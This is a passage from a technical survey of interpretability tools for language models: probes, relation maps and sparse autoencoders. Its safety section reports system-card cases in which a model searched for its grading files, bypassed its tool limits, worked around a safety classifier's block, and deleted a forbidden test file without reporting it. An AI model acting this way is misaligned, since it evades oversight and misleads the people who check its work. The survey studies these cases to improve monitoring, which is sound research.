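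The stories were simple, with two characters, two containers and a fixed template. Each test used 80 stories for which the model had answered correctly. The experiments also concern beliefs that the model attributes to characters rather than the model's own attitudes.

### Longer lists

Order of mention is a good guide with two drinks but a poor one with twenty. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models combine it with two other signals. Take the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The researchers replaced the activation at its last token with one from a different text, in which Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. The new answer depends on what the activation contains:

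| Content of the copied activation | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The position of the group, second | jam |
| The name in the question, Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the answer, pie | pie |

They call these signals positional, lexical and reflexive. The reflexive signal exists because a token cannot attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the token "Tim" comes before "tea" and cannot contain any information about it, so a model asked who loves tea cannot find Tim by searching for a name marked with "tea". It first needs a direct pointer to "Tim". To check that this signal was a pointer rather than the answer itself, the team took an activation pointing to "cod" and copied it into the model while it processed a text that did not contain "cod". The model did not answer "cod", but it did when the team copied the activation from one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word.

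In a list of twenty groups, position alone controlled the answer at the beginning and the end, but accounted for only about 20 percent of the behaviour of gemma-2-2b-it in the middle. The team fitted a formula for the score of the answer in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three signals point to. The positional term is a bell curve, widest for groups in the middle of the list. Each of the other two terms picks out exactly one group, with a weight that varies by group. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 against the model's. A rule that always chose $i_P$ scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely, because it put all its probability on one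 group when the model spread its probability over several neighbours.

The same mixture of signals appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The lexical signal weakened and the positional one became more blurred when up to 10,000 tokens of filler text separated the groups. The researchers suggest this may be why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

These results and Feng and Steinhardt's can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Feng and Steinhardt saw little change in the answers when they moved activations to new positions, but they moved them after the model had computed them. An identifier that encoded the order of mention when the model processed the word would not change when the activations were moved.

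### Two characters at one token

In the examples so far, each token carried information about one person or group. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, tested whether a token can carry information about two. They gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters, and trained probes on activations at the ends of sentences to recover the trait of every character described up to that point. There were 15 traits, so guessing would be right about 7 percent of the time. Probes with one direction per trait were right 29.7 percent of the time, compared with 47.0 percent for two directions and 56.3 percent for four.

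The probes found separate "slots" for the current character and the previous one. While the model reads about Bob, one direction encodes that Bob is cool and another encodes that Alice, the previous character, is tall. The two slots' weights have a correlation of only 0.11, so "tall" is represented very differently in each slot.

The model uses the previous-character slot only for some purposes. Replacing what Bob's tokens contained about Alice changed the answer to "Who came after Alice?" Adding "the previous character is uncool" at the word "cool" made the model more likely to report that neighbouring characters had opposite traits. But when the model was asked whether anyone in the list was tall, changing Bob's tokens had almost no effect, even though a probe could read Alice's height from them. Changing Alice's own tokens did change the answer.

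Other sentences require one word to carry two links. Bogdan and Lindsey gave models "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks," and asked who does what with which. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, often failed too. A model can score 75 percent by keeping one link per object and guessing the other, so even that score would not show success. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded on the original sentences too. They may store each subject with its verb as one combined vector, use slots more fully, or spread the two links over neighbouring tokens, but nobody has established which.

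For the weaker models, a readout that lists "Alice", "Bob", "prepare" and "consume" at the word "food" might leave out little that the model could use, because the model itself may not clearly distinguish who prepares the food from who consumes it. The stronger models do make this distinction, and the same list would hide it.

### Echoes and dark matter

These mechanisms are a problem for any readout that compares an activation with a fixed set of word vectors. In the earlier example, the matrix for the bitten party turned the vector for "man", (1, 2, 0), into (1, 0, 2). The inner products of this marked vector with the original word vectors are 4 for "bit", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "man", so "man" ranks last even though the concept is fully present.

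Wattenberg and Viégas call the extra copies of a concept "echo" vectors. They expected attention to produce them, since it copies information from one token to another through a matrix. The two slots in Qwen3-32B look like a real example, but they don't fully match the theory. In its idealised version, one rotation turns every concept into its echo, which would preserve the resemblances between concepts. Bogdan and Lindsey found that traits that resemble each other in one slot do not reliably resemble each other in the other (a correlation of 0.34).

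Echoes can also mislead someone who wants to change a model's behaviour. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a hypothetical case in which a layer adds information about the previous token to the current one. A toxic word would then leave one vector at its own token and an echo at the next. A probe trained on the next token would learn the echo and might detect toxicity well, but subtracting the echo might do little if the model relies on the original vector. Similarly, in the question about tall characters, the information was readable at Bob's tokens, but changing it there did nothing.

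They also warn about "dark matter", representations that the usual searches for meaningful directions miss. The clearest example is identifiers, which need to be far enough apart for the model to distinguish them but whose directions don't otherwise have to mean anything. When Feng and Steinhardt mixed identifiers in new proportions, the results still worked as identifiers as long as they were not too close together. Ranking the vocabulary by similarity to an identifier could produce a list of words, but the words would not describe the link.

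Another reason the Jacobian lens would miss identifiers is that it averages effects over many unrelated prompts. The same identifier would favour "Paris" in a text that links it to France and "Bangkok" in a text that links it to Thailand, so its effects should largely cancel. This is an inference from how the lens works, but it fits the earlier finding that roles could be decoded from full activations but not from the part the lens can express.

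Tensor products would create dark matter in another way. If every pair of concepts gets its own direction, 1,000 concepts produce a million directions, and most pairs are rare. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", which might be too rare for a search to find even if both of its parts are easy to find. They call all these arguments conjectural.

### Probes that pair concepts

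If identifiers link concepts, a readout could look for matching identifiers. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built one for Tulu-2-13b. It converts a text about two people into statements such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos), using only the activations. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each of four domains (names, countries, occupations and foods), a probe checks every token. It compares the activation with one vector per possible value and returns the best match, or nothing if no score passes a threshold.
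2. For each country, occupation or food it has found, the procedure measures how strongly that token's activation is bound to the activation at each name.
3. It pairs the value with the name that has the highest measure and outputs the statement.

The binding measure for two activations $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ is

$$d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_s^{\top} U S^2 U^{\top} Z_t$$

where the columns of $U$ are the directions in which identifiers differ and $S$ gives their weights. Suppose there are two such directions with squared weights 4 and 1, and projecting the activations onto them gives Alice (1, 0.2), Bob (−1, 0.1), Laos (0.8, −0.3) and Peru (−0.9, 0.4). The measures are then:

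| | Laos | Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3.14 | −3.52 |
| Bob | −3.23 | 3.64 |

The procedure pairs Laos with Alice and Peru with Bob.

To find $U$, Feng and colleagues first moved the two people's identifiers to their midpoint, so that the model could no longer link each person to a country and gave the right country a probability of one half. They then considered small changes, $x$ to the names and $y$ to the countries, with opposite signs for the two people. If $x$ and $y$ match as identifiers, the probability of the right answer, $F(x, y)$, goes up. The second derivative of $F$ with respect to $x$ and $y$ is a matrix that shows which directions match. Its 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, were enough to swap the links between people and countries. They also worked for a third person, although the team computed the matrix from texts about only two people.

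The team trained the probes on sentences from a template. It then tested them on new template texts, on short stories that GPT-3.5 had written from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. Each text contained six facts. The table compares the probes with asking the model directly. "Exact" is the share of texts with all six facts right and nothing added. "Overlap" is the number of statements in both the output and the correct set, divided by the number in at least one of them.

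| Text | Probes: exact | Asking: exact | Probes: overlap | Asking: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Short story | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish story | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Short story after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Spanish story, model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

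The last two rows show the main reason to want such a readout. The model's answers became useless, while the probes lost no accuracy in one case and kept much of it in the other. In a separate test with occupations and genders, the probes were less biased by stereotypes than the model's answers, but still showed some bias. Some of the bias therefore seems to enter when the model links a person to a gender, before it answers.

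The pairing step makes a large difference. If a readout found the concepts in all six facts but assigned half of them to the wrong person, three of the nine statements in the combined sets would match, an overlap of 0.33. The probes scored exactly this on template texts when the team replaced the binding directions with random ones.

Most errors on harder texts seem to be errors in detecting concepts. On the short stories, the four domain probes found the right set of values in 99, 92, 88 and 85 percent of texts. If their errors were independent, all four would be right in about 68 percent of texts, so pairing can account for only part of the drop to 55 percent. On the Spanish stories, the same calculation gives 35 percent, and the food probe did worst.

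The probes cover only three relations, with 14 to 60 values per domain. They also don't detect the relation itself. A country always produces LivesIn, so "Alice left Peru" and "Alice lives in Peru" would give the same statement if the probes paired Alice with Peru. The measure alone also couldn't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", because $d(Z_s, Z_t)$ equals $d(Z_t, Z_s)$. Feng and colleagues say that future probes would need to represent roles.

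With three people in the text, the measure no longer clearly separated the second person from the third, even though swaps along the same directions worked. The directions also partly reflected word order, as one would expect if the identifiers record order of mention.

The team also names changes over time as a gap, and later work on a larger model suggests it will be hard to close. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts in which operations change the contents of seven boxes. Probes on Llama-3.1-70B did not find the overall state of the boxes at the final token. The model may compute a box's contents only when a question requires it, as a lookback would allow. If so, a monitor would have to combine evidence from many tokens, because the complete state might not exist at any one of them.

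### Linear maps for single relations

Propositional probes read links that a text has just set up. Models also know relations from training, such as which instrument a musician plays. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that a simple map can read many of these from the activation at the subject's name:

$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W_r s + b_r$$

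Here $s$ is the activation at a name such as "Miles Davis". The matrix $W_r$ and the vector $b_r$ are specific to the relation "plays the instrument", and the constant $\beta$ corrects for a tendency to underestimate the size of the effect. The result is an approximate final activation, which the model's usual output step converts into "trumpet".

The matrix is an averaged Jacobian, as in the Jacobian lens. But Hernandez and colleagues averaged over eight examples of one relation instead of unrelated texts, which keeps the effect of that relation. The Jacobian lens can therefore show "Miles Davis" or parts of the name, while the relation map shows what the model associates with him for one relation. The team used the maps to build an "attribute lens", which displays the answer for a chosen relation at every layer and can reveal a fact that the model has retrieved but does not output.

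The researchers tested 47 relations, mainly on GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and only on facts that the model got right. In 48 percent of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. A linear regression fitted to the same number of examples worked less well, and so did the map without its matrix. The map failed on other relations that the model got right, such as the chief executives of companies, which suggests that the model computes those less directly. The test counted only the first token of each answer, so it has the same weakness with long names as a token lens.

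Later results suggest that the first estimate was somewhat pessimistic. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained its maps on many more examples per relation. Its maps predicted the answer word's own vector, for which Hernandez and colleagues had reported no linear map. They scored 0.69 on facts about people and 0.44 on facts about films. The score is the average of one divided by the right answer's rank, so 1 would mean that the right answer always came first. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that, for grammatical relations between forms of a word, the matrix alone did nearly as well as the full formula on GPT-J and Llama-7b.

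Someone still has to choose the relation and collect examples of it before using the map. The map also returns an answer for every subject, whether or not the model is using that fact. It would produce "trumpet" for Miles Davis even in a text about his childhood in Illinois, so an auditor would learn which facts the model has stored about a person but not which of them it is using.

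## Sparse feature dictionaries as a larger vocabulary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own set of concepts from a model's activations, whereas relation maps and propositional probes need someone to decide in advance what to look for. An SAE is a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few directions, called features, drawn from a dictionary of tens of thousands to a million or more. The features are trained to rebuild the activations as accurately as possible, so a concept can get a feature even if it has no token.

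### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $h$ into a long list of numbers $z$, and a decoder, which turns $z$ back into an approximate activation:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most of the numbers to zero. In the simplest design it is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ gives the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training adjusts both matrices over a large sample of activations to minimise

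$$\mathcal{L} = \|h-\hat h\|^2 + \beta\sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises codes that use many features, with $\beta$ setting how much this matters.

Suppose activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three features, "prompt" at (1, 0), "injection" at (0, 1) and "prompt injection" at (0.6, 0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each of its rows, (5, 0), (0, 5) and (3, 4), and subtracts 8 from each result. For the activation (1.3, 1.5), this gives −1.5, −0.5 and 1.9. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only "prompt injection" stays active, at 1.9. The table compares this code with one that uses the two separate words, and omits the decoder's constant.

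| Features used | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Loss with $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "prompt injection" at 1.9 | (1.14, 1.52) | 0.026 | 1.9 | 0.216 |
| "prompt" at 1.3, "injection" at 1.5 | (1.3, 1.5) | 0 | 2.8 | 0.280 |

The two words rebuild the activation perfectly, but the single feature has the lower loss. The J-lens also describes activations as sparse sums, but its vectors are fixed by the vocabulary, so it could only use "prompt" and "injection". An SAE can add a third direction for the combination if it is common enough in the training data, but it can't do this for every combination of concepts.

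The design of the SAE, rather than the tokenizer, now limits the vocabulary. Besides the ReLU, common designs are TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values, and JumpReLU, which removes values below a threshold. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each design assumes a particular arrangement of concepts. ReLU and JumpReLU features can separate concepts only by flat boundaries. TopK uses the same number of features for every activation, although some concepts take up more dimensions than others. For example, models seem to represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and a single direction can't represent a circle. In the paper's experiments, the standard designs missed concepts that didn't fit their assumptions, and a new design without those assumptions recovered some of the missed concepts.

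Size is another limit. An SAE usually covers one layer of one model. For a model with 5,120 numbers per activation, a dictionary of a million features needs about 10 billion weights. The J-lens matrix for the same layer has 26 million.

### Where the labels come from

The features of a newly trained SAE have numbers but no names. The usual way to name one is to run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and ask a language model what they have in common. Another way is to apply the logit lens or the J-lens to the feature's direction and list the tokens it promotes. A label based on example passages can be a phrase of any length, such as "prompt injection", but the lenses again give only a list of separate words.

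Gong and colleagues contrast this with their own method, which starts from a phrase and derives its vector. An SAE produces the vector first, so it can find a concept that nobody thought to propose, but someone then has to identify it. This takes a lot of work, because a single sentence can activate thousands of features across a model's layers. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) points out that many of the most active features reflect punctuation, formatting or general patterns of discourse.

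Researchers usually combine several kinds of evidence to interpret an important feature. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies models that misbehave widely after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Feature 10 was the most effective of those tested at steering the original model towards such misbehaviour. The training documents that activated it most were quotes from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training), it responded most to those that tried to give the assistant a different character. The researchers also read what the model wrote when they activated the feature artificially. They named it the "toxic persona" feature. The token "toxic" alone would not distinguish this concept from a poisonous chemical.

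### Features for abstract and multi-word concepts

The first large dictionaries already had such features. A 2024 dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet included features for the Golden Gate Bridge and sycophantic phrases. More recent work uses features to look for particular kinds of behavior. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes how the team picked out features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success), then flagged training transcripts in which one of them was unusually active.

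In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for files about how its work would be scored while a "strategic manipulation" feature was active. In another, it got around the limits of its tools to run shell commands, and features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were active. In a third, it was supposed to delete some files but had no tool for doing so, and a "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" feature was active while it considered emptying them instead.

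These labels are much more specific than a word such as "manipulation", but they still don't show the model's attitude to the concept. Features like these are also active when a model reads about manipulation or writes a story in which a character manipulates someone. Anthropic had to filter out such cases before reviewing the rest.

In another example, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model then planned to leave the setting out and add a comment telling the user to supply it. Features related to evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, though the text mentioned none of these. But free-text descriptions of the activations suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features reflected the act of circumventing a check, but not a belief that doing so was wrong.

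A dictionary can also lack a concept. In one task, the model was told not to modify any test files, but it deleted one and didn't mention this in its report. One active feature was related to self-aware rule breaking, but Anthropic found none for awareness of being graded. The free-text descriptions did mention a grader, at about 10 percent of tokens. Anthropic is inclined to trust the descriptions and suspects that the dictionary was too small to have learned the feature. If so, a missing feature, like a word missing from a J-lens list, is weak evidence that a model isn't representing a concept.

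### How much of a dictionary lies in the J-space

If features and J-lens vectors both stand for concepts, some of them should point in similar directions. To find out how many do, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to each feature's direction and measured how peaked the resulting token scores $s$ were, using their excess kurtosis:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(s-\bar s)^4\big]}{\big(\mathbb{E}\big[(s-\bar s)^2\big]\big)^2} - 3$$

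Here $\bar s$ is the average score. Normally distributed scores have $\kappa = 0$. If one token in a hundred scored 1 and the rest 0, $\kappa$ would be about 95, and if half scored 1 and the rest 0, it would be −2. So $\kappa$ is high when the feature aligns with a few J-lens vectors and low when it is spread over the vocabulary.

The feature mentioned earlier whose top tokens are forms of "limit" has a $\kappa$ of 20.9, which is at the 99.9th percentile. Its label, based on example texts, is "numeric constraints and ranges", and it is active on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", where the model is not about to write "limit". The top tokens convey the general idea, and the label narrows it to numerical limits. A feature for the first digit of a page range in an academic citation has a $\kappa$ of only 0.5, and its top tokens have nothing to do with page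 numbers.

Features that make the model write a particular word immediately also have a high $\kappa$. The team excluded these output features by checking the texts on which each feature was most active. They counted a feature as an output feature if the next token was among the feature's top ten tokens more than 10 percent of the time. The share of all dictionary features that were in the J-space but were not output features began to rise where the workspace starts and peaked at about 15 percent. These features were more strongly active than average, but in the second half of the workspace they were active less often.

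Some of the other 85 percent may represent concepts that the vocabulary lacks rather than bookkeeping, since such concepts can also have a low $\kappa$. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a feature may mix content from inside and outside the J-space.

When both methods have a direction for the same concept, the response of the next layer's MLP gives a clue about which is closer to the direction the model uses. Within the workspace, the MLP's response to J-lens vectors rose to about ten times its response to random directions. In the early workspace layers, it responded even more strongly to the 1 percent of features with the highest $\kappa$. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these features may approximate the underlying concepts better because each J-lens vector has to correspond to a single token.

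This is only suggestive, because the test applied each direction on its own, and an MLP's response can depend on whatever else is in the activation. The features also came from the top 1 percent of a large dictionary, while the J-lens vectors apparently went through no such selection. The attention results favoured the J-lens vectors. For each group of directions, the team looked for the attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) that best carry those directions from one token to another. The heads for J-lens vectors carried them more strongly and accurately than the heads for any group of features carried theirs.

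SAEs may also neglect some of the directions that matter most. Their loss counts only squared error, so directions with little variance contribute little to it, and the J-space holds only a small share of the variance. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tries to correct this by using the Jacobian, an idea borrowed from the J-lens, to find the directions that pass the most information to later layers. It then rescales the activations accordingly before training the dictionary.

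### Splitting the output matrix into features

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, apply the same idea to the other end of a lens. They train an SAE on the rows of the unembedding matrix $W_U$, so that each token's row $w_v$ becomes a sum of shared features $d_i$. If $\tilde h$ is the vector that a lens passes to this matrix, the token's score splits in the same way:

$$\tilde h\cdot w_v = \tilde h\cdot\mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,(\tilde h\cdot d_i) + \tilde h\cdot r_v$$

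Here $\mu$ is the average row, $z_{v,i}$ is the weight of feature $i$ in the token's row, and $r_v$ is the part of the row that the features do not reconstruct.

This can show which meaning of a word accounts for its score. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens on Qwen3.5-2B scored "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect". The features accounted for 20.43 of the difference and the remainder for −0.06, and the largest contributions came from features for software defects. He and colleagues then tested 20 ambiguous words in new contexts. Using eight features per meaning, they identified the right meaning 89.9 percent of the time, compared with 40.8 percent when they chose the features from shuffled labels and 95.8 percent when they used all of $\tilde h$. The method could help with ambiguous tokens such as "fictional".

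Most of the reconstructions are less precise than the one for "bug". Across six models, the features gave the right sign and an error of less than half the actual difference for 72 to 81 percent of the score differences tested. The best simpler method for each model did 9 to 17 percentage points worse.

The features also make it possible to compare lenses fitted on different texts. For a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, a J-lens fitted on English text showed "London", while one fitted on Chinese text showed the Chinese word for London. Both lenses read the same layer 26 activation in Qwen3.5-9B, and the same feature contributed most to both words' scores. English words in a readout may therefore come from the texts used to fit the lens, rather than show that the model works in English internally. On Ministral-3-8B, lenses fitted on different languages gave different top tokens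 for 64 to 100 percent of prompts, depending on the layer, compared with 1 to 10 percent for lenses fitted on different texts in the same language.

It is less clear how often the features agree when the words differ. A comment posted with an earlier version of *Sparse Readout Prism* reported the same dominant feature under the English and Chinese lenses on 77 of 80 prompts. The revised paper gives a lower figure of 75 percent at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, where the top tokens differed on 51 percent of the 80 prompts. That 75 percent includes prompts where the top tokens also matched. When the top tokens differed, the dominant feature was the same in 44 percent of cases on Qwen and 60 to 61 percent on Ministral, across all the layers tested. The text used to fit a lens therefore often affects more than the language of the readout.

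Fitting the dictionary took 6 to 12 hours on one A40 GPU, about as long as fitting a J-lens on 100 prompts. The dictionary helps separate the meanings of existing tokens, but it helps little with concepts that have no token of their own. For example, it can split the row for "injection" into medical and computing senses, but it can't represent "prompt injection" this way because that phrase has no row.

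### When a feature is active and what it does

A label based on example texts describes when a feature is active, which can be quite different from its effect on the output. *From Input to Output* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on words about cats but promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". Someone who strengthened this feature to get more mentions of cats might get more affectionate words instead.

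The same gap appears in safety work, where Anthropic found that features related to forbidden actions made Claude Mythos Preview more likely to take such actions in some contexts and less likely in others. The features probably reduced these actions by making the violation more prominent, which led to caution or refusal. Suppressing a feature because its label sounds dangerous could therefore make the model behave worse.

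Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, look for a feature's effect in the model's weights. They apply the output matrix to the feature's direction and check whether the tokens it promotes most form a coherent group, such as "freezer", "chilled" and "frozen". About a quarter of features in two Gemma-2 models passed, averaged over the layers, though the share depends on cutoffs the researchers chose. They also removed features that had passed, and compared the effect on each one's top token with the effect of removing a similar feature that had failed. The features that had passed had the larger effect in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the model and layer.

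The other three quarters may still have a precise function. For example, a feature can change which tokens attend to which without promoting any word. If a feature carried one of the pointers that models use to find who owns which drink, listing the tokens it promotes would not describe it.

In other cases, the list may be incoherent because the logit lens ignores the layers in between. A feature affects the output directly, and also indirectly, when later layers read it and respond. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, include both effects. For a feature with direction $v_i$ at layer $\ell$, the token scores are

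$$s_i = W_U\Big[\prod_{k>\ell}(I + J^k)\Big]v_i$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J^k$ describes how layer $k$ responds to a small change in its input. Without the $J^k$ terms, only the direct effect remains and the formula becomes the logit lens. A second version works backwards from the encoder to the model's input, and finds the tokens that would activate the feature most.

Lee and colleagues tested these lists using the top 25 tokens for each feature. They counted how many of the tokens that activate the feature in real sentences were on the backward list, and how many of the tokens that the feature promotes when strengthened were on the forward list. For comparison, they applied the logit lens to the same encoder or decoder vectors.

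| Model | Activating tokens found: logit lens | Activating tokens found: Query Lens | Promoted tokens found: logit lens | Promoted tokens found: Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.8% | 39.3% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.7% | 21.8% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.7% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.9% | 21.7% | 8.3% | 9.4% |

Query Lens is much better at finding what activates a feature, which could save researchers from searching large collections of text. It is only slightly better at finding the tokens a feature promotes, and still misses about 85 percent or more of them. The results are worst for features in early layers, because their effects go through the most processing afterward. Query Lens also describes each feature with a list of tokens, so even if an SAE has a single feature for "prompt injection", the reader may still see only "prompt" and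 "injection".

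## What sparse dictionaries do with combinations of concepts

Even a perfectly labelled dictionary doesn't show how its features fit together. A common phrase like "prompt injection" can get its own feature, but "the man bit the dog" is too rare, so a dictionary has to represent it with several features at once. Those features form an unordered list, like the tokens in a J-lens readout.

### Parts or whole combinations

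Suppose a model can combine any of 1,000 agents with any of 1,000 patients and any of 100 relations. A dictionary with a separate feature for each proposition would need 1,000 × 1,000 × 100 = 100 million features. With 5,120 numbers per activation, the dictionary would need about a trillion weights for one layer. It would need even more to represent negation and the difference between believing something and wanting it.

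A dictionary needs far fewer features if each represents a single concept rather than a combination. For example, 1,100 features can cover 100 actions and 1,000 people and things that can each be agent or patient. But the same three features, for "dog", "bite" and "man", are active whether the dog bites the man or the man bites the dog.

One compromise is to use role-specific features, such as one for "dog as agent" and another for "dog as patient". The dictionary then needs 1,000 + 1,000 + 100 = 2,100 features and can tell the two sentences apart. But when one activation contains several events, the features don't show which agent, patient and relation belong together. A lens with separate vectors for each role would have the same problem. If three events have different agents, patients and relations, each relation could go with any agent and any patient, so the list of active features fits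 3! × 3! = 36 sets of events.

Zhang and McCoy (2026) found in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that SAEs can learn role-specific features, at least from very regular sentences. They filled a subject-verb-object template with 77 occupations and five verbs, producing nearly 30,000 sentences from only 159 role-specific parts, such as "actor as subject". They trained SAEs on the activations at the full stop and measured how reliably a feature was more active when its part was present than when it was absent. An uninformative feature would score 50 percent. Ordinary TopK SAEs scored 94 to 98 percent on three language models and 73 to 93 percent on three models that convert a text into a single vector. SAEs that were also trained on labels for the parts scored at least 97 percent on all six models.

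Every sentence was in the active voice, so the subject was always both the one acting and the first noun. A feature for "chef as subject" could therefore represent either role or word order. Passive sentences such as "the chef will be seen by the actor" would separate the two, because the chef comes first but is not the one acting. Each sentence also described only one event.

Zhang and McCoy also built role-specific features by formula, using tensor products to multiply concept vectors by role vectors. These features scored 95 to 100 percent. The formula uses the same "chef" vector in "chef as subject" and "chef as object", but an SAE lists the two as separate features, so someone reading the dictionary would have to work out that both concern chefs.

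Labels can make such features more reliable. *AlignSAE* (2025) reserves one feature for each relation and trains on labelled examples so that the correct feature is the most active. But someone has to choose the relations in advance, as with propositional probes, which loses the main advantage of a dictionary.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily divide concepts into cleaner parts. As it grows, a feature for mathematics may split into features for algebra and geometry. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, examined a simpler concept, the first letter of a word, because the right answer is always clear. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, "starts with L" had split into features for lowercase l and capital L. This split does little harm, since both features are easy to recognise and together cover the concept.

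Absorption is harder to notice. Another SAE had a feature that was active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" was active instead, and it also carried the information about the first letter. Its direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" component from its direction.

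The sparsity penalty explains this. Let "starts with S" be the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" add (0, 1), so the activation for "short" is (1, 1). The table compares two dictionaries that both rebuild every activation exactly. Words starting with S make up 25 percent of the text and "short" makes up 5 percent. Chanin and colleagues used these frequencies for a general concept and a specific one in a simulation.

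| Dictionary | Active on "short" | Penalty on "short" | Penalty on other S words | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | "starts with S" at 1, "short" at 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Absorbed | "short, starting with S" at 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.27 |

Training favors the second dictionary, even though its "starts with S" feature has an exception that the label doesn't indicate. In the simulation, the SAE recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only with another.

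The same saving applies to any two concepts that often occur together. A merged feature reduces the penalty by 0.59 each time they coincide, but it takes up a place in the dictionary. If two unrelated concepts each occur once in 1,000 tokens, they coincide about once in a million tokens, and a feature for the pair would save almost nothing. Dictionaries therefore tend to have single features for common combinations and to represent rare ones with a separate feature for each concept. An auditor may be looking for an unusual plan, and the dictionary will usually show only its parts.

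Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not remove it. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes another kind of mixing, which comes from the reconstruction error. If an SAE has only one feature to represent both a general concept and a specific concept that implies it, the direction that minimizes this error lies between the general concept and the sum of the two. A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent this.

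These faults matter for monitoring. A "deception" feature might not activate on a common type of deception that has its own feature, so someone watching only the "deception" feature would miss those cases.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

An SAE may learn each concept correctly from common combinations and still fail when the same concepts occur in a new combination. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) tested this with artificial activations whose true concepts were known. Each activation was a sum of a few concept directions, typically ten, out of as many as 10,000. There were more concepts than dimensions, as researchers believe there are in language models.

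The team withheld certain combinations of concepts from training. When concept 1 was active, the other active concepts came from the first half of the list in training and from the second half in the test. The task was to tell whether concept 1 had a strength above 0.5. A method can do well in training by tracking the concepts that usually accompany concept 1, but this shortcut fails in the test.

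SAEs could fail because the dictionary contains the wrong directions, or because the encoder, which has to identify the active features in one step, chooses wrongly from good directions. To separate these causes, the team replaced the encoder with a slower solver that searches for the best sparse code for each activation. The recovery score in the table is the average correlation between each true concept and its best-matching feature, so 1 is perfect.

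| Dictionary | How the method finds the active features | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by the SAE | SAE encoder | about 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by the SAE | Solver | about 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned together with the solver | Solver | about 0.75–0.95 in smaller problems |
| True directions | Solver | at least 0.95 |

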